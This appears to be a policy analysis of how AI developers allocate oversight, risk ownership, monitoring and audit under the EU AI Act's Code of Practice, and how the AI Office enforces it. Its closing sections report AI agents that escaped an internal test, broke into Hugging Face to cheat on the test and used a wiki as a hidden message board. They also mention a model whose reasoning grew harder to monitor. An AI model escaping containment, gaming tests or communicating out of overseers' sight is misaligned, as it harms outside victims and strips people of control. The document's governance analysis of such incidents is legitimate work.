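| xAI (August 2025) | Not stated | Role: risk owners, posts not specified | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Body: board | Not stated | Posts: executive officers for AI governance, who also decide on release | Body: internal audit |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Not stated | Closest post: senior vice president for model development | Closest post: chief security officer | Not stated |
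| Meta, not a signatory (July 2025) | Not stated | Body: a leadership team, members not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Ownership and assurance have the most gaps, for different reasons. Most of these companies built their frameworks around the decision whether to release a model, so the frameworks describe committees and approvals. Ownership of a risk continues between release decisions, and it falls to an executive who would often prefer to be judged on something else. Assurance requires an audit function with technical knowledge, which a young company may not have.

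### How far the independent comparisons go

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute set short descriptions of eight companies' policies beside the Code's text. It compared the policies on decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight, culture and transparency, but gave no scores. It found no public safety framework at three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai reported three teams working on safety, with 20 to 30 technical staff in total, so a company can have safety staff without a public document that explains who is in charge.

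This design works well for finding missing roles, but it makes the Code look stricter than it is. The institute says signatories "will" have a board committee and a designated audit role, although in the final Code these are only conditions for the presumption. The table also counts security audits as assurance, which makes OpenAI and Anthropic look better. Without those audits, the audit row would be nearly empty.

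A month later, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Governance was one of four parts, alongside risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

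The last figure is the most informative for responsibility duties, because it means that developers could improve a great deal by copying each other. The table above supports this, since a company with xAI's risk owners, Microsoft's internal audit and a board committee would cover three of the four responsibilities. But an overall score measures the quality of a whole framework, including matters such as numerical limits on acceptable risk. It doesn't measure compliance with Measure 8.1, and a company that allocated responsibilities perfectly could still score badly.

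A third comparison, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for precedents for the measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the complaint that the drafters invented duties unknown to the industry. It is much weaker evidence of compliance, because a passage can be relevant to a measure without satisfying it, and the researchers did not try to judge compliance.

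All three comparisons date from 2025, before OpenAI published its governance framework and Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic's board is now notified later, and a new comparison would have to count that as weaker oversight when decisions are made, even though the policy as a whole gives outsiders more to read.

### Risk culture and the dismissals at OpenAI

Public documents contain even less about risk culture than about roles, but they describe the channels staff can use to raise concerns. At Anthropic, staff can report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer, a board member must receive it. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises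 not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

Wide access to information may strengthen risk culture as much as a reporting channel does, because employees can only challenge decisions they know about. Anthropic commits to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. OpenAI lets staff see summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, within limits of confidentiality, and tracks and investigates concerns reported under its policy on raising them, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute found no internal reporting channel or protection against retaliation in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, though both may have general company policies on the subject.

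A dispute in October 2026 strained OpenAI's arrangements. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

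The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator that also wrote the sample Framework, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

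The two accounts may partly describe the same events. A company can regard a message to an evaluator as a leak while the sender regards it as ordinary work. Which view is right depends on what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and the public accounts establish neither.

The Code's indicator on retaliation would probably not help the researchers, even if their account is correct. It is meant for people who take information to competent authorities, and METR is a private organisation with no regulatory powers. The indicator would probably have applied if they had sent the same material to the AI Office.

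This is an odd result, because the Code relies on outside evaluators. In METR's sample Framework, a company gives them access to its most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, and to records of the models' reasoning. Some employees have to talk to these evaluators, and the conversations may be most useful when an employee points out a weakness that management would have left out. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, so it can't let every employee share everything. But it could state in its Framework who decides what evaluators may see, and let staff appeal a refusal to the board committee.

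The indicators on open challenge and anonymous staff surveys are more relevant to this case. A survey of OpenAI's safety staff before and after October would be better evidence of whether there was a chilling effect than either side's statement.

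## How do the duties fit different boards and controlled companies?

The Code assigns its four responsibilities to parts of a "management body", a term that few American technology companies use. The term comes from EU banking law. *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), usually known as the Capital Requirements Directive, defines a bank's management body as the body or bodies that set its strategy and oversee its managers' decisions, including the people who effectively direct the business. The management body "in its supervisory function" is that body when it oversees those decisions. The Code's glossary follows these definitions closely.

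The directive came after the financial crisis. In its recitals, the European Union (2013) blamed weak governance at some banks for excessive risk-taking that led to their failure. It wanted effective oversight in every member state, but companies have one board in some countries and two in others, so the directive's definitions are "purely functional" and favour no particular structure.

According to the same recitals, legislators made the rules for banks binding because much of the earlier governance framework had rested on voluntary codes of conduct, and banks had not put sound practices in place. The AI code uses the vocabulary of that reform but is also voluntary.

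They also left out a useful rule from the directive, which requires member states to identify who is responsible where national law splits the two functions between different bodies or board members. An AI developer has to identify that person or body itself, and no EU government can do it for a company incorporated in Delaware.

### Two boards

A German stock corporation (AG) fits the Code's wording best because German law assigns supervision and management to separate boards. The supervisory board appoints the management board, and nobody can sit on both. If Quillmere, the hypothetical developer, were an AG, its risk committee would belong to the supervisory board, and its heads of research and product and its chief risk officer would sit on the management board.

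That seat would protect the risk officer, but only because of the company's legal form. If Quillmere were an American company, its chief executive could dismiss the officer, whereas if it were German, only the supervisory board could do so, and only for good cause. A shareholders' vote of no confidence can count as good cause, so a majority owner still has some influence.

Few overseers in other countries start with as much power as a German supervisory board. The board is not allowed to run the business, but it can demand reports, inspect the books and require its own consent for certain kinds of transaction. Quillmere's board could require its consent for the release of new frontier models. If it refused, the managers could appeal to the shareholders, who would need a three-quarters majority to override the refusal.

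### One board, and the American officer

Companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland normally have a single board of executives and non-executives. The directors who do not run the business, or a committee of them, must then perform the supervisory function. Under the banking directive, these directors should challenge strategy constructively, scrutinise management's performance and satisfy themselves that risk controls are sound.

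European Union law bars anyone with an executive role from the nomination committees of significant banks. The Code has no such rule for risk committees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the company's Safety and Security Committee from its creation in May 2024 until that September. The committee became much easier to describe as supervisory after he left.

The executive side is harder to identify. The presumption in Measure 8.1 assigns risk ownership and monitoring to "members of the management body in its executive function", and one person at a large company cannot do both. On many American boards, the chief executive is the only executive. The heads of research, product and risk hold senior posts as officers but are not directors. If only directors counted, an ordinary American developer could not meet the presumption.

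Banking law has a separate category for such people, "senior management", which it defines as those who exercise executive functions and answer to the management body for day-to-day management. The Commission's 2021 proposal to amend the directive went further and limited the category to people who are not members of the management body (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)663*, 2024). Under that definition, Quillmere's head of research would be outside the management body.

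Importing that distinction into the Code would be a mistake, because the Code has no category of senior management and one of its examples of a suitable monitor is a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", who would rarely sit on the board. The principle of *effet utile*, which the European Commission applied in its October study of Commitment 8, also supports reading the Code so that American companies can use the presumption. Officers who run the business should therefore count. Because the glossary calls for a "corporate organ appointed pursuant to national law", a cautious company could have its board formally establish an executive committee and appoint those officers to it.

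| Responsibility | German AG | UK or Irish company | US corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Committee of the supervisory board | Committee of non-executive directors | Committee of outside directors |
| Ownership | Management board members for research and products | Executives for research and products, some with board seats | Officers for research and products, usually without board seats |
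| Support and monitoring | Another management board member | Chief risk officer, on the board or an executive committee | Chief risk officer, usually without a board seat |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit, with direct access to the supervisory board | Head of internal audit, reporting to the audit committee | Head of internal audit, reporting to the audit committee |

### Founders with voting control

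Every allocation in the table depends on overseers being able to disagree with the people in charge and keep their seats, which is doubtful where one person controls the votes. Suppose again that three weeks before launch, tests show that a new model teaches beginners to write malware. Could the overseers get the results, stop the release and still be in office a year later?

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was Meta's chair and chief executive and held about three-fifths of its shareholder votes. American directors generally have a right to inspect company records that bear on their duties, so Meta's directors could demand the test results if they knew the tests existed. A majority of the board could block the release, but a risk committee could do so only if the board had given it that power. The directors would also know that Zuckerberg could decline to re-elect anyone who voted against him.

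Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025 and sat on its board while someone else ran the company. On paper, that puts the people with the most power over Alphabet on the supervisory side. This could work well if they were more cautious than the executives, but it would be awkward if either also helped to build the models.

Google's main operating company is a limited liability company owned by Alphabet. American law lets the owner of such a company run it without a board of directors. Google may therefore have to rely on Alphabet's board for its supervisory function, although Google itself signed the Code.

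US stock exchanges exempt companies with a majority shareholder from the rule that most directors be independent, but they still require an independent audit committee. The Code gives an audit committee as an example of a suitable overseer, so it is probably the best body to oversee systemic risk in a controlled company. Its members would need technical help, and the majority shareholder would still elect them.

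Under EU law, a bank could not have Meta's arrangement. Article 88 of the original directive barred the chair of a bank's supervisory side from also being chief executive unless the bank justified it and the supervisor agreed. The European Central Bank applied the French version of this ban to regional banks in the Crédit Agricole group, reasoning that the ban existed so that non-executives could challenge the bank's strategy. The General Court of the European Union (2018) upheld its decisions. The latest revision of the directive removes the supervisor's power to make exceptions, according to Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024).

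Even the stricter ban lets a chair hold executive posts other than chief executive, as the EBF, a federation that represents Europe's banks, points out. If a similar ban applied to AI developers, a founder could give up the title of chief executive, remain chair and take charge of research. The ban also doesn't restrict voting control, so it would have allowed Alphabet's arrangement.

Controlled companies have an advantage in that a founder who cannot be outvoted can delay a profitable release for six months, whereas the directors of a widely held company may fear a revolt by investors. But control makes the founder's judgment matter more, whether it is good or bad. Oversight is needed when that judgment is bad, which is also when the founder is most likely to want to replace the directors.

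### A developer inside a larger group

xAI has been part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs and controls, since February 2026. The Code's responsibilities belong to the signatory, so someone has to decide whether xAI's overseers should come from its own board, if it still has one, or from the board of SpaceX.

Neither xAI's own board nor a committee of SpaceX directors is a very promising place for these duties. A parent company that owns all of xAI's shares can fill xAI's board with the parent's employees. SpaceX directors would have more standing, but they also have to oversee rockets and satellites, and they would depend on Musk's votes as Meta's directors depend on Zuckerberg's. A SpaceX committee could obtain the malware results if Musk or the managers under him allowed it. If it refused a release he wanted, he would probably replace its members or take away its powers.

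xAI must send the AI Office any update to its Framework. If the February merger changed the people overseeing systemic risk, the AI Office should have a record of who or what replaced them.

### A nonprofit parent and a trust

OpenAI and Anthropic both created bodies meant to be free from investors' control. Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the main operating company and can remove them. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general set out at the time, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the operating company's board meetings as an observer and receives its safety information.

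This committee would do well in the malware case because it can get the test results, it has an express power to stop the launch, and investors cannot vote it out. It is a much stronger candidate for the Code's oversight role than the Irish board that OpenAI gave that role for EU purposes. OpenAI already sends the committee material updates to its governance framework, so it could also name the committee to the role with few changes.

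A legally independent board may still give way under pressure. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. They lost because the company could not function without the people who objected, not because anyone had outvoted them. A committee that halted a major release might face the same threat.

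The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove directors, but they have no ordinary right to approve a release, and they usually see a Risk Report only after management has approved it. Under version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic also shares its plans for improving safeguards with the board, the Trust and all full-time employees, so the trustees might learn of the malware problem in time to object. To stop the launch, they would have to persuade the board or start replacing directors, which could easily take longer than three weeks.

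The trustees are better placed to keep their positions in a dispute. They choose their own successors, so no executive or investor can simply appoint friendlier ones. But as Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible safeguard against trustees who behave badly, though it also makes the Trust's independence depend on stockholders not uniting against it.

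### A European subsidiary as the legal provider

There is a reasonable case for other American developers to follow OpenAI in making an Irish subsidiary their EU provider, with its board overseeing systemic risk. The AI Act's duties fall on the provider, so it makes sense for the provider's directors to check that it meets them. Irish directors owe duties to the Irish company and must exercise their own judgment. Since that company places the model on the EU market, its board should be able to refuse to do so. The AI Office would also have a board within its jurisdiction to question.

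The case against is that the researchers, chips and test results are mostly elsewhere. OpenAI's framework does not give the Irish board a right to approve material updates or mention sending it the results for a particular model. If the directors heard about the malware finding from the executives who wanted to launch, they would have little means of checking what they were told.

They would also be easy to replace, because the owner of an Irish company can remove its directors by a simple majority. Irish law also allows a director nominated by a shareholder to take that shareholder's interests into account. If they did refuse, the model would stay off the EU market, but a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

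A small subsidiary of a large company cannot use the Code's relaxations for small companies. The EU's definition of an SME counts linked companies together, so an Irish company with fifty employees and an American parent with thousands is not an SME. It therefore can't meet the presumption by making a single director responsible for oversight.

Banking law deals with this problem by regulating the parent too. A 2019 amendment extended the directive's definition of "institution" to certain holding companies, so that governance rules could apply across a whole group. A legislator could do the same for AI developers, but the Code cannot, because it binds only its signatories. A signatory can still give the oversight role to a committee of its parent.

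A subsidiary board could still be useful if the group agreed in writing to send it every safety recommendation on the day management received it, gave it money for its own technical adviser and accepted that it could withhold an EU release. At least some of its directors should not work for the group. Board procedures matter too, and Passador expects that board secretaries will have to build AI governance into them so that directors understand the risks. In a subsidiary, that could mean making someone in Dublin responsible for checking that the promised test results have arrived.

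### What "another suitable independent body" could mean

The Code sets no test for the "suitable independent body" that may take on oversight. Its glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines "independent external" as a person or organisation that does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for management, and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. Measure 8.1 omits the word "external", so that definition does not directly apply.

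Applying the test anyway would have odd results. The OpenAI Foundation has a large financial stake in OpenAI, so its Safety and Security Committee might fail even though it can halt releases, while a panel of professors with carefully written contracts and no power might pass. An overseer needs some connection to the company to control anything, but an outside evaluator doesn't need one.

The word "another" may be more helpful. The Code refers to the supervisory side of the management body "or another suitable independent body", which seems to assume that the supervisory side is itself suitable and independent. If so, a committee of the controller's employees would not qualify just by being a board committee. The argument is not conclusive, because the presumption's condition on oversight omits "another".

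When one person appoints all the overseers, they could still be independent if they are hard to remove. Judges rule against the governments that appointed them largely because those governments cannot dismiss them for it. A controlled developer could give the members of its oversight body fixed terms, allow removal only for misconduct and let them tell the AI Office why they left. A controller can usually rewrite a company's internal rules, so the members would also want these protections in their contracts. Putting the protections in the Framework too would help a little more, since the company would have to explain any change to the AI Office.

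A developer can also restrict its controller by technical means. For systems that can automate much of AI research, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy recommends controls that would stop even a chief executive from getting around the rules on how people may use a model. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot promise to follow it alone. Such controls would make it harder for a controller to use a dangerous model privately after a risk committee had objected, but they would not give the committee power over a public release.

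### Flexible wording or fixed criteria

A practical argument for the flexible wording is that a rule written for ordinary companies in 2024 might have required a committee of the provider's own board, and so not counted oversight by the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust. In a related objection from banks to their own rules, one *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* argues that directors in countries with one-tier boards act collectively, and that assigning responsibilities to individual directors conflicts with company law. The objection is weaker against the Code, which assigns oversight to a committee and does not change company law.

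Strict independence criteria could also exclude the people best able to do the job. Many people who can judge whether a safety test is convincing have recently worked for a large developer or own shares in one. A committee of retired lawyers might be independent but not know which questions to ask.

Banks nevertheless have fixed rules on many of these points. Significant banks need risk, nomination, remuneration and audit committees, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Financial Regulation*. Article 76 of the European Union directive also requires that their risk staff be able to report directly to the supervisory side, independently of senior management, where necessary. Commitment 8 does not give a developer's risk officer this right.

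Regulators have also set criteria for independence. ESMA and EBA (2026), the EU's securities and banking authorities, published draft guidelines on the suitability of board members in February. Their 2021 guidelines presume that a director is not independent if, for example, the director is or represents a controlling shareholder, held a top post at the bank within the past three years or has sat on its board for twelve years. The bank can try to persuade its supervisor otherwise. Zuckerberg, Page and Brin would all fail this test, but a director whom Zuckerberg elected would not fail for that reason alone.

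This is tolerable in banking law because supervisors also vet directors and can object to unsuitable ones. The AI Office has no power to vet a developer's directors, so the company would apply the same criteria itself. A controller could then choose someone who has no business ties or shares but is unlikely to disagree with the controller, and the appointment would still appear to meet the criteria.

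It would be better to let signatories choose the body but specify what it must be able to do. The AI Office could state in guidance that a suitable independent body includes none of the executives it oversees, receives test results without asking, and can take an objection to whoever has the power to stop a release. It could also ask signatories to report the removal of any member and give reasons. These measures would not stop Musk or Zuckerberg from replacing a director, but the AI Office would learn of the dismissal while it could still ask about the model.

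## How does the EU check and enforce the allocation?

Until 2 August 2026, a provider that refused to tell the AI Office who managed its systemic risks faced no fine under the AI Act. Since then, the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand information, test models, request changes and fine providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the first tool of choice, with the formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

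Dialogue works well for questions about internal organisation, because an official can ask for an organisation chart and may get it the same week. But the Act's fines for misleading answers apply only to replies to formal requests, so a vague reply in a dialogue probably carries no penalty of its own.

### What each power can bring out

| Power | What the Commission can do | Evidence about responsibility |
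|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and other information it needs to assess compliance | Role descriptions, committee minutes, release approvals, risk budgets, dates of vacancies |
| Article 92 | Test a model, itself or through independent experts | Dangerous abilities that the provider missed, which lead to questions about who ran and checked its tests |
| Article 93 | Request measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Promises about roles that a provider makes to avoid such a request |
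| Article 101 | Fine the provider | The provider's written defence, which may have to explain who decided what |

Article 91 is the most useful of these for checking an allocation. A Framework may mention only posts, but the Office can formally ask who held each post and when. It can also request minutes, which would show whether the risk committee discussed a particular test result, and budgets, which would show whether the risk officer had any staff. The Office must state the purpose of its request and specify the information it wants, so it can't ask for everything. A company's lawyers may also answer on its behalf, so the executive who managed the risk need not write any of the reply.

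A model evaluation reveals much less about who is in charge. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how providers must give access and how the Commission chooses its experts. The law firm CMS noted that the draft regulation let the Commission ask for source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model. None of this identifies a manager, but before the AI Office asks for access, it may open a structured dialogue about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures, which could easily cover who is responsible for them.

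Article 93, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. It does not mention Article 55, which covers systemic risk. For systemic risk, the Commission's options are to request mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict the model's availability. It therefore probably cannot order a provider to fill a risk post just because the post is empty. It might get the same result by agreement. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a structured dialogue usually comes before an order, and that the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers in that dialogue binding.

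These articles also give the Commission no power to interview employees or search offices. Under the Digital Services Act, it can search offices and interview people who consent. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Until it has such access, the AI Office depends on documents and on people who come forward.

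The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure Whistleblower Tool for people who work with providers. The Code's drafters had asked for something similar a year earlier. The AI Office promises to treat reports confidentially. A risk analyst could use the tool to report that nobody has run the risk team since March, which might not appear in any document the AI Office holds. Two other channels, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, are less likely to produce this kind of evidence because outsiders rarely know who does what inside a developer.

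### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler concludes from the requests that the Office expects companies to have used the year before enforcement to prepare.

Accounts differ on who received the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, declined to name companies in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but confirmed that the recipients included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the reported recipients. The list is doubtful for at least OpenAI and Anthropic.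 Virkkunen said the Commission did not send requests to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some, and the Commission has said it was in close contact with both companies.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered the security of models and their physical infrastructure, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. None of the reported questions was directly about internal responsibility. The one on outside recommendations comes closest, since a provider can hardly explain how it handles a recommendation without saying who receives it and who can reject it. Mondaq adds that the Office asked what incident-response protocols apply when a model breaks out of its test environment, and a good answer to that would also have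 to include roles.

The Commission took a harder tone in September, after further reports about OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", Cornelißen reports.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their systems (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both for further information, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices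 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Their answers about these changes should show whether either company moved responsibility from one executive to another after the summer.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may open in December or January, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission itself said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

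### Thirty-six people

The unit that uses the new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Swiss think tank Pour Demain thinks the AI Office's projected staffing looks inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. These experts can help it judge a test for dangerous capabilities, but computer scientists have no particular training in working out from two years of minutes whether a risk committee did its job, which is closer to a bank examiner's work.

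With so few staff, the Office will probably look closely at a company's internal responsibilities only after something has gone wrong. Three non-governmental organisations, including Pour Demain, complained in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on the use of computing power. Such checks would also help with Commitment 8, because a risk team's share of the chips is one of the few resources an outsider could in principle measure.

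Martino Lena has a different concern, which more staff would not resolve. Many of the judgment calls developers make look like technical findings in their documents. In its published account of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Someone decided that this was acceptable, and OpenAI released the model. Martino Lena argues that outsiders have no basis for attributing responsibility for such choices unless they can recognize them as choices, and proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which providers must explain such choices.

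Article 91 already lets the Office ask who approved the release of Astra and on what grounds, so it doesn't strictly need such a list. But it can only ask about decisions it knows about, and a standard list would spare 36 people from having to find each one separately.

### An empty post at Quillmere

Suppose Quillmere, the hypothetical developer, has signed the Code. Its chief risk officer resigns in March, and by September no executive has taken over monitoring systemic risk. An analyst reports this through the Whistleblower Tool. The Commission would have to establish four things before it could fine Quillmere for breaching Article 55.

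| What the Commission must show | Likely evidence | Quillmere's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| No executive did the monitoring | Role descriptions, appointment dates, minutes | The general counsel did it under another title |
| Article 55 applied to the model | Training computation, release date | The model was already on the market before August 2025, or the conduct was research before release |
| Quillmere failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk | A test result that nobody followed up, a safeguard that nobody checked | The tests took place and the safeguards worked |
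| The failure was intentional or negligent | Warnings from staff, promises in the Framework | Quillmere was recruiting, had arranged cover and had told the AI Office |

The release date matters because full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This transitional rule will not help Quillmere much if it has released newer models since, because the same vacancy affects them.

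Most cases would depend on the third row, because leaving the post empty breaches the Code but does not by itself breach the Act. Suppose tests in May showed that a new model gave beginners real help with malware, and the head of product added safeguards and had an outside tester confirm that they worked. Quillmere would then have assessed and mitigated the risk without a risk officer, so the Commission would have a weak case. It would do better to use the compliance dialogue to press Quillmere to fill the post.

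Suppose instead that the finding stayed in a report that no executive read, and Quillmere released the model without extra safeguards. The vacancy helps to explain the failure and also helps to prove negligence, since Quillmere's own Framework assigned an executive to check the safeguards. The Commission would not have to wait for an attack, because Article 55 concerns "possible" systemic risks. Signing the Code makes Quillmere's position worse in one respect, because a company that had never written down who should check its safeguards could dispute whether anyone needed to.

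The Commission's easiest case would be one in which Quillmere lied about the vacancy. If Quillmere replied to a formal request that its "risk function continues to monitor all models", knowing that nobody had run that function for six months, the Commission could fine it without proving a breach of Article 55. Article 101 allows a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the Commission could prove this with the reply and a staff list. The same article also allows fines for ignoring a request, refusing a measure under Article 93, or withholding access to a model. In practice, according to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for silence.

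### How large the fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If Quillmere's turnover was 20 billion euros, the maximum would be 600 million euros. For turnovers below 500 million euros, the fixed amount applies, which can be harsh. A developer with a turnover of 100 million euros could in theory be fined 15% of it.

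Quillmere would be very unlikely to pay 600 million euros for a six-month vacancy. Fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. A vacancy that had no consequences would deserve a small fine or none, but leaving the malware report unread could justify a large one, particularly if staff had repeatedly asked for someone to be put in charge.

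Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*.

The law is less clear about whose turnover counts when the provider is a subsidiary. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention its corporate group. If Quillmere's Irish subsidiary were the provider and earned 2 billion of the group's 20 billion euros, the maximum fine could be 60 million euros on a literal reading, compared with 600 million if the group's turnover counted. The Commission would presumably argue for using the group's turnover, as EU competition law generally allows, because a developer could otherwise reduce its maximum fine by choosing a small subsidiary as its provider.

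The requirement of intent or negligence protects companies less than it may seem to. In a 2023 data protection case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice ruled on a similar requirement and held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. The regulator does not have to identify the individual who committed the breach, and the company's managers need not have known about it.

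If the same approach applies to Article 101, as seems likely, Quillmere could not escape a fine by showing that nobody in particular was responsible for reading the malware report. The Commission could also enforce Article 55 without finding out who should have acted. An official with limited time might prove that the company was negligent and not investigate who was responsible.

### Whether the Act can reach a manager

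Article 101 fines are imposed on the provider. A provider can be an individual, so a person who developed a model and placed it on the market could in principle be fined. A head of research who works for a company is not the provider, however much influence they had over the model.

The Act has no other sanction that would apply to an individual executive, such as a ban on holding a senior post or a fine for approving a misleading reply. Member states set penalties for breaches of other parts of the Act, but those apply to "operators", such as providers, importers and companies that use AI systems. The Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models. Forging minutes for the AI Office might be a crime under national law, but an executive who only neglected a risk for six months would face whatever discipline the employer chose to impose.

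Quillmere's shareholders would therefore bear the cost of the fine, even if the chief executive had refused to replace the risk officer. The AI Office could describe that refusal in its decision, and the company's directors or a court hearing a shareholder claim could act on it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI revealed five days later that agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had carried out the attack during an internal test. Stan reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. OpenAI notified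 the AI Office. Anthropic later disclosed that one of its models had reached three outside organisations during testing.

The Code makes incident response part of risk ownership, so the head of research would normally be responsible for the response if agents escaped during internal testing. Security engineers would have to shut the agents down and lawyers would draft the report, but one executive should be able to direct both and decide what to tell the victim.

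Under this arrangement, the person managing the response may also have approved the test, which would give them a reason to call the escape a freak event and restart testing quickly. The monitoring executive is supposed to act as a check on that person.

An outsider can't tell from OpenAI's published governance framework which executive had this job in July. The AI Office could find out by reading the full Framework or by requesting the internal record of the incident, including who received the first alert, who ordered the shutdown and who approved the report.

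The Office would learn at least as much from the dates on which people heard of an incident as from their names. Under the Code, signatories must send an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. Suppose an engineer recognised the traffic to Hugging Face on a Monday and the head of research heard about it on Friday. The company would surely want to count from Friday, but the Office could reasonably count from Monday. There would be less room for dispute if the provider had decided in advance who must be told of such a suspicion.

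In a second incident, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman would not say when. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. If the report was late, one executive might have chosen to wait, or several might each have thought another was dealing with it. To find out which, the Commission would have to ask for the company's internal messages.

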